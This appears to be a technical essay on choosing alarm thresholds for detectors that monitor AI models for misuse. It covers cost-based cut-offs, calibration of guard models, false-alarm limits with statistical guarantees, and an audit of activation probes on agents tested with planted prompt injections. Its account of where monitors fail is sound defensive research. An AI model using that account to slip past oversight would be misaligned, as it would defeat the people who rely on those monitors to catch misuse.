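An alarm adds F − N to the cost of a harmless case and saves M − T on a harmful one. Suppose each alarm leads to a $10 review and each missed case does $1,000 of damage. If the review prevents all the damage, a correct alarm costs $10, and the cut-off is 10 / (10 + 990), or 1%. If the reviewer usually arrives after half of the damage is done, a correct alarm costs $510 and the cut-off rises to 2%. If the review prevents nothing, M − T is negative and no alarm is worth raising. Elkan requires both differences to be positive, because otherwise the cheapest policy is to flag everything or to flag nothing.

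He also warns against measuring the four costs from different starting points. In a well-known dataset of German loan applicants, the listed costs are 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for both correct decisions. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same amount of money whoever the applicant was. The 1 is the profit on a good loan, so the table should list it as a gain from lending. This mistake distorts the totals but leaves the cut-off at 1/6, because F − N is still 1. A bank that counted the profit twice, as a gain from lending and as a loss from refusing, would get a cut-off of 2/7 and refuse too few people.

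### The likelihood ratio and the slope of the ROC curve

Many anomaly scores are not probabilities. Operators can then work with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common a given score is among harmful cases as among harmless ones. Bayes' theorem connects it to the probability of harm:

p / (1 − p) = b / (1 − b) × likelihood ratio.

The left side is the odds that the case is harmful. An alarm is worth raising when those odds are above F / M, and so when the likelihood ratio is above

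(1 − b)·F / (b·M).

In the worked example this is 4,999 / 100, or about 50. A conversation should trigger an alarm if its score is at least 50 times as common in misuse as in harmless use.

The same number, 50, is the slope of the ROC curve at the operating point with the lowest expected cost. Lowering the threshold slightly raises the detection rate in proportion to how common the newly flagged scores are among anomalies, and the false-alarm rate in proportion to how common they are among normal cases, so the slope at any threshold is the likelihood ratio there. If there are only a few candidate thresholds, the best point is the one where the target slope lies between the slopes of the two line segments that meet there (Drummond and Holte, 2005, *Cost Curves*). The segment from C to B has a slope of about 333 and the one from B to A about 22, so B is again the best choice.

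The likelihood-ratio cut-off and the target slope depend on the base rate, but the probability cut-off doesn't, because an accurate probability already accounts for it. An operator who has accurate probabilities but also adjusts the cut-off for rarity would require odds of misuse of 50 to 1 instead of 1 to 100. The operator would then flag only conversations that are at least 98% likely to be misuse, as if a false alarm were 50 times as bad as a miss.

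The opposite mistake is to use probabilities that reflect the wrong base rate. Developers often train detectors on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and the resulting probabilities are correct only if half of all real cases are harmful. Elkan's correction, in odds form, multiplies the detector's odds by the real base-rate odds and divides by those of the training data. In the worked example, this means dividing the detector's odds by 4,999, so a score of 98%, or 49 to 1, becomes a real probability of about 1%. The right cut-off on this detector's scale is therefore 98%. An operator who used 1% would flag a conversation even if its score were nearly 100 times as common in harmless use as in harmful use. The correction assumes that real misuse looks like the misuse in the training data and is only rarer.

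### Calibration or a direct search

The probability cut-off requires a calibrated detector, meaning one whose probabilities are accurate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the probabilities need to be accurate only at the cut-off. Elsewhere, the scores only need to fall on the correct side of it. If the costs or the base rate change, the probabilities must also be accurate at the new cut-off.

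An overconfident detector makes high probabilities too high and low ones too low, so it raises too few alarms when the cut-off is as low as 1%. Suppose a detector squares the true odds, turning 1 to 10 into 1 to 100. An operator who applies the 1% cut-off to its scores will flag only conversations with a true probability above about 9%, as if the cost ratio were 10. Of the four candidates, C has the lowest cost at that ratio, so the operator would end up around C, with a daily cost of about 12,100 instead of 7,000.

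This is a realistic worry for AI monitoring. Guard models are language models that screen the prompts and answers of other models. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident, and that their probabilities were far off when users tried to jailbreak the model being screened.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) shows that when such an error puts a case on the wrong side of the cut-off, the expected loss is (F + M) times the distance between the case's true probability and the cut-off. At a cost ratio of 100, wrongly passing a conversation with a true probability of 1.5% has an expected loss of about half the cost of a false alarm. At a true probability of 30%, the loss is about 29 times the cost of a false alarm. Small errors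 near the cut-off cause little loss, so operators should worry most about dangerous cases that get very low scores.

Engineers can recalibrate a detector by comparing its scores with what reviewers found. Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant, which would exactly undo the squaring in the example. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases to the observed rates, so it can correct errors of almost any shape but needs more data. Roy compared such methods on the telephone-customer dataset, and isotonic regression performed best for four of five models. Temperature scaling failed on models trained with extra weight on the rarer class, because their scores clustered near 0 and 1.

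More than a quarter of Roy's customers cancelled, so he had plenty of examples. It is much harder to get enough examples of misuse. If reviewers labelled 1,000 conversations with scores near 1% and found ten cases of misuse, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Labelling that many conversations would take one analyst about three weeks at the pace Morin and Moore estimate.

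The alternative is to calculate the total cost at each candidate threshold on labelled cases and choose the threshold with the lowest total. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, note that this works with any anomaly score that ranks cases well. The labelled sample usually contains a much larger share of harmful cases than real traffic does, so operators should take only the detection and false-alarm rates from it and use the real base rate in the cost formula.

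A direct search can give a clear answer even with few harmful cases. Suppose the operators have 20 confirmed cases of misuse, of which B catches 14 and C catches eight. Each case represents ten of the 200 a day, so catching one more is worth 1,000 false alarms. Lowering the threshold from B to A adds 9,000 false alarms, so A would have to catch nine more of the 20 to justify them. Only six are left, so A is worse than B on this sample even if it catches all 20. Lowering the threshold from C to B adds only 900 false alarms, which one extra catch would justify, and B catches six more. The operators can therefore choose B with some confidence, although they know its detection rate only to within about 20 percentage points.

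With noisier data, the search can go badly wrong. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* looks for the lowest-cost threshold on the German loan data. Testing thresholds on applicants held out of training gives 0.02, far below the 1/6 that Elkan's formula gives for accurate probabilities. Either the model is badly overconfident or the search is noisy, and with only 300 defaulters in the dataset it could be both. Repeating the search on the model's training data raises the threshold to 0.28, which the guide describes as a symptom of overfitting.

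Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that moving the threshold is as good as recalibrating, provided that cases with higher scores really are riskier on average. Both methods require labelled harmful cases, so a clean sample is not enough. But with recalibration, operators can recompute the threshold when the costs change instead of searching for it again.

Neither method helps when the detector gives the same score to cases with different risks. Suppose 1,000 conversations all score 1%, but half come from a group with a true rate of 0.1% and half from a group with a true rate of 1.9%. Flagging them all costs 990, and passing them all costs 1,000. Flagging only the riskier half would cost about 540, but no threshold can separate the two halves because their scores are identical. The operators would need a better detector or more information, such as the account's history.

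Developers can also build the costs into training by making the detector's training penalty for a miss 100 times as large. Elkan argued that a related practice, changing the mix of training examples, has little effect on the standard methods he examined. He recommended instead training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that weighting errors by their costs during training can make a model's predictions worse. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, counting a missed case 99 times as much as a false alarm. When they instead trained without the weights and adjusted the predictions afterwards, the weighted loss was lower at every stage of training and in every run. They explain that heavy weights push all predictions towards pneumonia, so learning to tell moderately suspicious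 X-rays apart does little to reduce the loss. They found the same in a second task, sorting everyday images. Two tasks don't prove a general rule, but adjusting afterwards has the further advantage that the model doesn't need retraining when the costs change.

### Costs that vary from case to case

If operators know the costs for each case, they can calculate a separate cut-off for each. A scikit-learn example, adapted from Elkan, uses card payments. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, while refusing one costs €5 in annoyance. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while refusing one is worth €50. By the general formula, the bank should refuse a €5 payment if the probability of fraud is above 8.5%, and a €2,000 payment if it is above 2.1%.

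Even with these costs, scikit-learn searches for a single threshold for all payments, and finds 0.03. On the test half of the data, the bank makes €249,433 with this threshold, €244,920 with the default of 0.5, and €221,445 if it approves everything. Separate thresholds for different payments could earn more, but only if the probabilities are accurate.

For misuse of AI models, the cost of missing a case is as uncertain as whether the case is harmful. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, recommends a method that estimates both for each case. Suppose missing the mildest kind of misuse costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, and missing the worst kind costs 1,250 times as much. A request with a 0.1% chance of being the worst kind then has an expected miss cost of 1.25 false alarms, so it should trigger an alarm. A request with a 5% chance of being the mildest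 kind has an expected miss cost of 0.5 false alarms, so it should pass. A detector that reports only the overall probability of misuse would wrongly rank the second request above the first.

### When a detector barely beats having none

The lowest-cost threshold may still save very little. In *Severe Class Imbalance*, Drummond and Holte compare detectors with two policies that need no detector: ignoring every case and flagging every case. They measure what fraction of the cost a detector saves relative to the less costly of these two policies. In their main model, the scores of harmful and harmless cases form two overlapping bell curves, and the threshold is always optimal.

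The results in this model depend on the weights of the harmless and harmful groups, where a group's weight is the number of cases times the cost of getting one wrong. When the two groups have equal weight, a good detector removes 80% of the cost. When harmless cases weigh ten times as much, the same detector removes about half, and at 50 to 1 it removes about a quarter. As harmless cases gain weight, the best threshold rises and more harmful cases fall below it. A better algorithm cannot fix this if the two groups overlap in everything the detector can observe.

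At a cost ratio of 100, harmless conversations in the worked example weigh 999,800 and harmful ones 200 × 100, which is also about 50 to 1. Drummond and Holte's detector would catch about 80 of the 200 cases there with 2,500 false alarms, and reduce the cost from 20,000 to about 14,400. B reduces it to 7,000, a saving of 65%, because the example's detector is much better. It catches 90% of misuse at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and theirs would catch about 59%. The saving also depends on the cost ratio:

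| Cost ratio | Best candidate | Its cost | Cheaper policy without a detector | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 180 | Ignore everything: 200 | 10% |
| 10 | C | 1,300 | Ignore everything: 2,000 | 35% |
| 100 | B | 7,000 | Ignore everything: 20,000 | 65% |
| 5,000 | A | 110,000 | Flag everything: 999,800 | 89% |
| 50,000 | A | 1,010,000 | Flag everything: 999,800 | None |

The detector is most useful when flagging every conversation would cost about as much as flagging none, which happens here when a miss costs about 5,000 times as much as a false alarm. If misses cost much less than that, flagging nothing is nearly as good as using the detector. If they cost far more, even A's 20 misses a day cost more than flagging every conversation, although no real service could flag a million conversations a day.

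How severe the limit is depends on the most suspicious scores. At a cost ratio of 100, a detector beats ignoring everything only if some scores are at least 50 times as common among harmful cases as among harmless ones. When Drummond and Holte replaced the bell curves with distributions that have more extreme values, the best possible detector was no better than ignoring everything at an imbalance of only 8 to 1. With such distributions, the likelihood ratio stops rising however extreme the score gets. The limit disappears if a large share of harmful cases get scores that harmless cases never get. Blatant misuse may come close to this, since three quarters of D's alarms are correct.

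The argument also assumes that ten misses cost ten times as much as one, so it does not apply to a search in which a few good finds are enough, or to the all-or-nothing losses that Kontorovich and colleagues describe.

In *Learning to Live with False Alarms*, Drummond and Holte argue that if harmful events are rare and not very costly, operators should wait for them to happen. If the events are costly, operators should accept many false alarms and show unhappy users the calculation that justifies them. Drummond and Holte also argue that a small percentage saving is rarely worth having, even for a large company. This is less convincing, because a saving is worthwhile if it exceeds the cost of the detector. At a cost ratio of 1, D saves the equivalent of 20 false alarms a day. If each costs $10, that is $200 a day, enough to run a small program but not to employ an analyst.

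They advise considering a different alarm unit before looking for a better algorithm. To predict wheel failures on trains, for example, one could raise alarms for a whole axle or car instead of a single wheel. A larger share of units would then have failures, and a mechanic could still find the bad wheel. A company that monitors an AI model could likewise raise alarms for accounts instead of messages.

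Comparing a detector with these simple policies can change how good its results look. In scikit-learn's loan example, tuning the threshold reduced the cost on the test data by 42%, from 232 to 134. But the test data contained 175 applicants who would repay and 75 who would not, so refusing everyone would have cost 175. The default threshold was therefore worse than using no model, and the tuned threshold saved only 23% compared with refusing everyone.

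### Savings from replacing F1

Setting the threshold by cost instead of by the best F1 score can save a lot, but the size of the saving depends heavily on the assumed cost ratio. Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues, in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, propose a replacement for F1 called the cost score. With P for precision and r for the cost ratio, it is

(1/P − 1)·d + r·(1 − d).

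The first term is the number of false alarms per harmful case, and the second is the miss rate times the cost ratio. At B in the worked example, the score is 5 + 30 = 35, and multiplying by the 200 harmful cases gives the same 7,000 as before. The cost score is therefore the expected-cost formula written in quantities F1 users already know. It has no separate term for the base rate, but precision depends on the base rate, so operators still have to measure precision on realistic data.

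Marwah and colleagues trained detectors on five datasets, two of network intrusions and one each of card fraud, phishing and flaws in source code. They report an average saving of 49% over the best-F1 threshold when the costs are unequal. This figure combines an average saving of 33% when a miss was ten times as costly as a false alarm, as security teams usually assume, and 65% when a false alarm was ten times as costly as a miss. At equal costs, the average saving was about 6%, with no saving on three of the datasets. The researchers chose these ratios only as illustrations. They also seem to have measured the savings on the same data they used to choose the thresholds, which makes the savings look larger than they would be on new cases.

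The largest saving, 86%, was on the source-code dataset with a cost ratio of 0.1. There, the best-F1 threshold cost about six times as much as switching the detector off. The new threshold caught only 23% of the flaws and cost 16% less than switching the detector off. Most of the 86% saving therefore came from raising far fewer alarms, and very little came from detecting flaws.

Switching from the F1 threshold to a cost-based one saves a lot when the real cost ratio is far from the one that F1 implies. By the rule that Lipton and colleagues proved, the best F1 of 0.58 on the source-code data implies a ratio of about 2.4. The saving was 21% at a real ratio of 10, which is about four times the implied ratio, and 86% at a ratio of 0.1, which is 24 times smaller than the implied ratio. The worked example shows the same pattern. F1 selects C, which also has the lowest cost at a ratio of 10, so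 switching saves nothing there, but it saves 42% at a ratio of 100 and 75% at 1,000.

Roy's saving on telephone customers depends on a similar assumption. He counted a cost of $50 for every offer, whether or not the customer was about to leave, so the general formula gives a cut-off of $50 divided by the bills that a departing customer would have paid. For someone who pays $60 a month, the cut-off is 3.5% if the company counts 24 months of bills. If it counted only six months, the cut-off would be 14%, much closer to the best-F1 threshold, and the saving would shrink.

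Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, claim a much larger effect for security alerts. Assuming that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, they applied a cut-off of 1/11 to calibrated scores and reported that this reduced costs "by orders of magnitude". One of the rules they compared it with applies a cut-off of 0.7 to uncalibrated scores, which would make sense only if a false alarm were more than twice as bad as a miss. Under their assumed costs, almost any lower cut-off would look good by comparison. Their system also has a safety rule that raises an alarm for uncertain cases below the cut-off, but it defines uncertain as a probability between 45% and 55%. All such cases are already above 1/11, so the rule never raises an extra alarm.

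## Setting the threshold from a limit on false alarms

To calculate a threshold from costs, operators need a cost estimate for each type of error and enough harmful cases to measure the detection rate. Many operators have neither, so they set a limit on false alarms instead, such as 0.1% of harmless conversations, and use the lowest threshold that stays within it. In the worked example, B is the lowest threshold within a 0.1% limit.

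The main advantage of this method is that it needs only a clean sample, however rare the harm is (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation* (Umsonst, Ruths and Sandberg, 2021) gives the example of a power grid, where sensors and generators can fail and attackers can break in. Nobody knows in advance which of these will happen, or how often a given threshold would detect them, but operators usually have data from normal days.

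A limit also spares people from putting a cost on errors when they can't bring themselves to do so. Li, Tong and Li (2020), in *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification*, consider it ethically impossible to put a cost on telling a cancer patient that they are healthy. Limiting false alarms also keeps people listening to the alarm. Umsonst and colleagues cite a survey in which 460 anaesthetists said they had deliberately turned off an alarm device, and 68% of them said one reason was too many false alarms.

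### The best rule under a limit

Suppose the false-alarm rate may be at most α. The rule with the highest detection rate within this limit flags the cases whose likelihood ratio is above some number k, with k just high enough to bring the false-alarm rate down to α. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved this result, now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, in 1933.

Flagging a group of cases adds to both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The group's likelihood ratio is the first increase divided by the second. Flagging the groups with the highest ratios first, and stopping when the false-alarm limit is reached, therefore gives the most detections the limit allows.

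To prove it, compare the likelihood-ratio rule with any rival that keeps to the limit. Ignore the cases that both rules flag. The cases that only the likelihood-ratio rule flags add f₁ to its false-alarm rate and d₁ to its detection rate. The cases that only the rival flags add f₂ and d₂ to the rival's rates. Then:

- d₁ ≥ k·f₁, because those cases all have a likelihood ratio above k.
- d₂ ≤ k·f₂, because the likelihood-ratio rule left those cases out, so their ratio is at most k.
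- f₁ ≥ f₂, because the likelihood-ratio rule uses the whole limit and the rival can't use more.

So d₁ ≥ k·f₁ ≥ k·f₂ ≥ d₂, and the rival detects no more than the likelihood-ratio rule.

The lemma only helps if higher scores go with higher likelihood ratios. A detector trained on normal data alone measures how unusual a case is, so nightly backups and other harmless but unusual events may cause many of the false alarms that the limit allows. A threshold can still keep false alarms within the limit, but a better detector would catch more anomalies with the same number of false alarms.

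### The price that a limit implies

Minimising cost also leads to a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, so every limit corresponds to a cost ratio. Li and colleagues describe this as a one-to-one correspondence that holds when the true error rates are known. Rearranging the earlier cut-off formula gives

cost ratio = (1 − b) / (b·k).

The slope of the ROC curve is about 333 on one side of threshold B and 22 on the other, so k lies between those values. With 4,999 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the implied ratio of the cost of a missed detection to the cost of a false alarm is between 15 and 225. An operator who chooses B because of a 0.1% limit is accepting 15 false alarms for each extra detection but not 225, even if no one has considered that tradeoff. With a limit of 0.01%, the operator would choose C and not accept even 15 false alarms for each extra detection.

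The number of extra false alarms per extra detection changes with the base rate. If misuse became ten times as common and the detector stayed the same, moving from B to A would add about 22 false alarms per extra detection instead of 225. Someone willing to accept 100 false alarms per extra detection should then switch to A, but the 0.1% limit rules A out. Operators who set a limit should therefore use whatever harmful cases they have to work out how many false alarms it prevents for each detection it loses, and check that they would be willing to defend that ratio.

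### What the limit should count

A harmless conversation with an AI agent can contain dozens of steps, and a detector that checks every step has dozens of chances to interrupt it. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows how quickly these chances add up. If each step has a false-alarm rate of p and the steps are independent, a harmless task with n steps triggers at least one alarm with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 5% per step, this gives:

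| Steps in the task | Harmless tasks with at least one alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

In practice, steps are rarely independent, because a task that looks odd at one step tends to look odd at the next. If a task has ten steps, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm per task can be anywhere from 5%, if the same tasks trigger every false alarm, to 50%, if no task triggers more than one. Data on single steps can't show where in this range a detector falls, no matter how much is collected.

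The limit should therefore apply to whatever an alarm interrupts, usually the conversation or the task. Operators can score each conversation by its highest-scoring step and set the threshold on those scores. They then don't need to know how the steps depend on each other.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) limit the share of harmless sessions that are flagged, because one false flag can interrupt an otherwise harmless session. Their detector, Iris Cyber Probe, scores every token (a word or part of a word) that an AI model reads or writes. They chose a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in one dataset. On new sessions from the same sources, it flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and caught 93.1% of the harmful passages.

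The same threshold flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from elsewhere, although some ran to a million tokens. It flagged 5.73% of 750 harmless requests about cybersecurity. A threshold that gives a 5% false-alarm rate on one kind of traffic can give a tenth of that on another, so the clean sample has to resemble the traffic the detector will monitor.

### Time between false alarms

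A camera feed or sensor reading isn't divided into conversations, so operators limit the number of false alarms in a given period. If each check has a false-alarm rate of α and the checks are independent, the average gap between false alarms is 1/α checks (Steland, 2025, *Adaptive Thresholds for Monitoring and Screening in Imbalanced Samples*). For a camera that records 25 frames a second, a rate of 0.1% per frame means a false alarm every 40 seconds on average. One false alarm a day would require a rate of about one in 2.2 million frames.

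A detector that judges each frame separately would miss a lot at such a strict setting, so engineers add up the evidence over time. Doshi and Yilmaz (2020), in *Online Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, give each frame a number δ that is usually negative for normal footage and positive for unusual footage. They keep a running total s that never falls below zero:

new s = the larger of (old s + δ) and 0.

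An alarm goes off when the total s exceeds a threshold h. One strange frame has little effect on s, but a lasting anomaly pushes it up. Doshi and Yilmaz show that, with enough training data, the average gap between false alarms is at least e^(ωh) frames, where ω is the positive number for which e^(ωδ) averages 1 over normal footage. To get an average gap of at least T frames, operators can therefore set h to ln(T)/ω.

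A higher h also delays the alarm, but the delay grows slowly. Suppose ω is 1 and a traffic accident adds 0.5 to the total per frame. For one false alarm a day, h is 14.6 and the alarm comes after about 29 frames, just over a second. For one false alarm every ten days, h is 16.9 and the alarm comes after about 34 frames. Making false alarms ten times as rare adds only a fifth of a second to the delay here. The delay matters more for faint anomalies. One that adds 0.01 per frame takes about a minute to reach the threshold for one false alarm a day, and if it ends sooner, the detector misses it.

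The proof assumes that δ varies independently from frame to frame in normal footage. This is doubtful because neighbouring frames look alike, but the gaps that Doshi and Yilmaz measured on three public video datasets agreed with their bound. An operator with months of normal footage can also count the false alarms at each h.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Suppose the operators in the worked example have a clean sample of 10,000 conversations and want a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%. If they use the obvious method and choose a threshold that exactly ten of the conversations exceed, the threshold will vary from sample to sample, and the true false-alarm rate will be above 0.1% about 58% of the time. Li and colleagues found the same problem in simulations, where classifiers that met a 10% limit on a sample did not reliably meet it in the population.

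A slightly higher threshold comes with a guarantee. The procedure has four steps:

1. Finish the detector, and don't change it afterwards.
2. Collect n independent harmless conversations that played no part in its training, and give each one its highest score.
3. Sort these scores from highest to lowest.
4. Use the r-th highest as the threshold, and raise an alarm only for scores above it.

Statisticians call these sorted values order statistics. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 0.1% only if fewer than r members of the clean sample are among the most suspicious 0.1% of all harmless conversations. The number of sample members in that group follows a binomial distribution, so operators can calculate the chance that it is below r, and choose the largest r for which this chance is at most 5%. They can then be 95% confident of keeping to the limit, whatever the distribution of the scores.

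For 10,000 conversations and a limit of 0.1%, r is 5. Only four conversations in the sample exceed the threshold, instead of ten (0.1% of the sample), and the true false-alarm rate is about 0.05% on average. A larger sample brings the average rate closer to the limit. With 100,000 conversations, r is 84 and the average rate is 0.084%.

The same reasoning gives the smallest sample that can certify a limit at all. The safest choice is r = 1, which uses the highest score in the sample as the threshold. For a 5% limit, this fails only if none of the n conversations comes from the most suspicious 5%. The chance of that is 0.95ⁿ, which has to be at most 0.05, so

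n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4.

At least 59 independent harmless conversations are therefore needed. With 58, even the highest score isn't a safe enough threshold. The minimum is roughly three divided by the limit:

| False-alarm limit | Smallest clean sample for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 |

The minimum sample usually gives a threshold that is much too high. With 59 conversations, the true false-alarm rate averages 1.7%, about a third of the 5% limit, so the detector misses cases it could have caught. Umsonst and colleagues ask for a stronger guarantee, that the true rate is neither far above nor far below the target. To be 95% sure that it is between 4% and 6%, they need 18,460 harmless cases with their most general formula, 4,239 with a sharper one, and roughly 1,800 with an exact calculation.

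Certification can also lower the detection rate in larger samples. In one of Gao's tests, an ordinary threshold set for a 10% false-alarm limit detected 81.3% of target cases but had a false-alarm rate of 11.4%. The certified threshold detected 77.8%, with a false-alarm rate of 8.7%.

The guarantee requires the cases in the clean sample to be independent, and ten messages from one conversation are not. The sample also has to come from the same kind of traffic as the live cases, which may stop being true after launch. Finally, the sample should contain no misuse. At the example's base rate, 10,000 unchecked conversations would contain about two cases of misuse, probably with very high scores. The fifth-highest score overall might then be the third-highest among the harmless conversations. The limit on false alarms would still hold, but the threshold would be higher than necessary.

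### Extreme-value fits and conformal p-values

A limit of 0.001% requires about 300,000 clean conversations, which few operators can check. Extreme-value theory offers a way to extrapolate from fewer. For many distributions, the scores beyond a high level u approximately follow

share above t = share above u × (1 + ξ(t − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ describes how spread out the high scores are and ξ how heavy the tail is. Operators fit σ and ξ to the highest scores in the clean sample and solve for the t that gives the rate they want.

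The result is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose 100 of 10,000 clean conversations score above 5, and the fit gives σ = 1 and ξ close to 0. The threshold for a rate of 0.001% is then 11.9. If ξ is really 0.2, the true rate at that threshold is 0.013%, or 13 times the limit. An estimate of ξ from 100 scores has a standard error of about 0.1, so the operators could easily make this mistake. The fit also fails if a rare kind of harmless work that is absent from the sample gets extreme scores. Gao avoids extrapolation and sets no threshold when the sample is too small to certify one.

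Conformal prediction is a family of methods that compare each new case directly with the clean sample. The conformal p-value of a new case is

(1 + number of clean cases that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

A harmless new case from the same source as the clean ones has a p-value at or below α with probability at most α. Flagging every case with a p-value of at most 5% therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. This needs only 19 clean cases, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/20.

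This method needs fewer than 59 cases because its guarantee is weaker. The 5% is an average over all the clean samples the operators might have drawn. With 19 cases, there is about a 38% chance that the sample they drew gives a true false-alarm rate above 5%. A company that will use one threshold for months should prefer the order-statistic guarantee, because its false-alarm rate depends on the one sample it drew.

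| Method | Clean cases needed for a 0.1% limit | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Order statistics | 2,995 | The true rate is within the limit in 95% of samples |
| Conformal p-values | 999 | The true rate is within the limit on average over samples |
| Extreme-value fit | No fixed minimum | None unless the fitted curve is right |

### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

A false-alarm limit restricts the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm. Operators could instead restrict the share of alarms that are false, which is 1 minus the precision. The long-run average of this share is called the false discovery rate. At B, the false-alarm rate is only 0.1%, but 88% of alarms are false. At C, 56% of alarms are false. If operators wanted at most half of their alarms to be false, only D would pass.

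The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, works with p-values. Given m cases in a day and a largest acceptable false share of q, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k·q/m, and flags the k cases with the smallest p-values. The reasoning is that a p-value cut-off of t produces about m·t false alarms, so with k alarms in total, the false share is about m·t/k.

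With 1,000,000 conversations a day and q = 50%, raising 100 alarms would require p-values of 0.00005 or less. A conformal p-value can't be that small unless the clean sample has at least 19,999 conversations.

With a limit on the false discovery rate, the operators can lower the threshold when misuse becomes more common. If there were 2,000 cases a day instead of 200, only 42% of B's alarms would be false, and the operators could lower the threshold from D to B. With a limit on the false-alarm rate, the threshold would stay the same. The false discovery rate is therefore a sensible target for reviewers, who want their time to be well spent. The false-alarm rate is better for protecting innocent users, because each of them runs the same small risk of a false alarm however many other people misuse the service.

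### High AUROC with few detections

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless under a strict limit on false alarms. If every harmful case scored higher than 95% of harmless cases but lower than the other 5%, the AUROC would be 0.95, but the detector would catch nothing if false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless cases.

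In October 2026, Gao published an audit of activation monitors, which are probes like the one Google uses for Gemini. In each of four tests, Gao compared a detector that used only visible information, such as the text, with a probe and with a combination of the two. He set the thresholds in advance for false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%, using separate clean cases and the order-statistic rule with 95% confidence.

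The most demanding test used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent reads emails and other content that may contain planted instructions. The agent attempted each task ten times, and the detectors had to predict in which attempts it would obey the planted instruction. Gao treated each group of ten attempts as one case. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered an alarm, and as a detection if any unsafe attempt did.

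| What the detector predicts | Detector | AUROC | Clean cases | False alarms, 5% limit | Detections, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Detections, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Combined | 0.957 | 69 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusals by the model | Combined | 0.935 | 372 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| Obeying planted instructions | Probe, last token | 0.803 | 100 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
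| Obeying planted instructions | Probe, average over tokens | 0.922 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| Failing a browser task | Probe | 0.874 | 23 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The probe that averaged over tokens had an AUROC of 0.9215 on single attempts, but at the 5% limit it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. It also raised no false alarms, even at the 10% limit. Its threshold was above almost every score in the test. With 100 clean cases, the rule uses the second-highest score as the threshold for a 5% limit, so two clean cases with unusually high scores are enough to make the threshold too high.

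By contrast, the last-token probe, Gao's main choice for this test, exceeded the 10% limit, with false alarms on 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). The text-based and combined detectors both had a false-alarm rate of 20.0%. If the clean cases and the test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been only 0.17%. The two sets contained different tasks, and a guarantee based on one set didn't hold for the other.

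The browser test had only 23 clean cases, too few to set a threshold for either limit, so Gao set none. A detector without a threshold never raises a false alarm, but he warns against reporting its false-alarm rate as zero.

The planted-instruction test had only 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, fewer than the minimum of 40 Gao had planned, so the true detection rate of the averaging probe could be as high as 9%. Gao also warns that the ten attempts are a deliberate stress test. When he counted only one attempt per case and set new thresholds, the text-based detector's false-alarm rate at the 10% limit was 8.8% instead of 20.0%.

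None of this means that probes don't work. In the high-stakes test, adding the probe to the text-based detector raised detection at the 5% limit from 37.8% to 64.2%. Gao's argument is that an AUROC can't tell an operator whether a detector will be useful at the limit they have chosen. In an exploratory experiment on refusals, he trained a probe to do well at low false-alarm rates only. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. (He had already seen the test results by then, and a similar attempt for the 5% limit made detection worse.)

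Alfano and colleagues found a similar result for single requests about cyberattacks. Their probe had the highest AUROC, 0.962, but three language models used as detectors did better on average at false-alarm rates below 10%.

### Tied scores

Some detectors can't meet a strict limit on false alarms because they give too many cases the same score. If 30% of harmless conversations get the highest possible score, any threshold flags either at least 30% of them or no conversations at all.

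Pramod and colleagues set a 10% limit on false alarms when they asked language models to rate how suspicious a conversation was, on a scale from 1 to 10. They averaged five ratings to get more distinct scores. In conversations with planted instructions, they still couldn't get the false-alarm rate below 63% for a monitor that judged the intent behind the conversation, or below 86% for another monitor.

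The harmless conversations in this test contained malicious text, but the agent had ignored the planted instruction and finished the user's task. When the researchers asked the first model to rate the agent's latest action instead, it caught 99.7% of the harmful conversations within the 10% limit. The ties came from asking the wrong question, and a finer scale would not have helped much.

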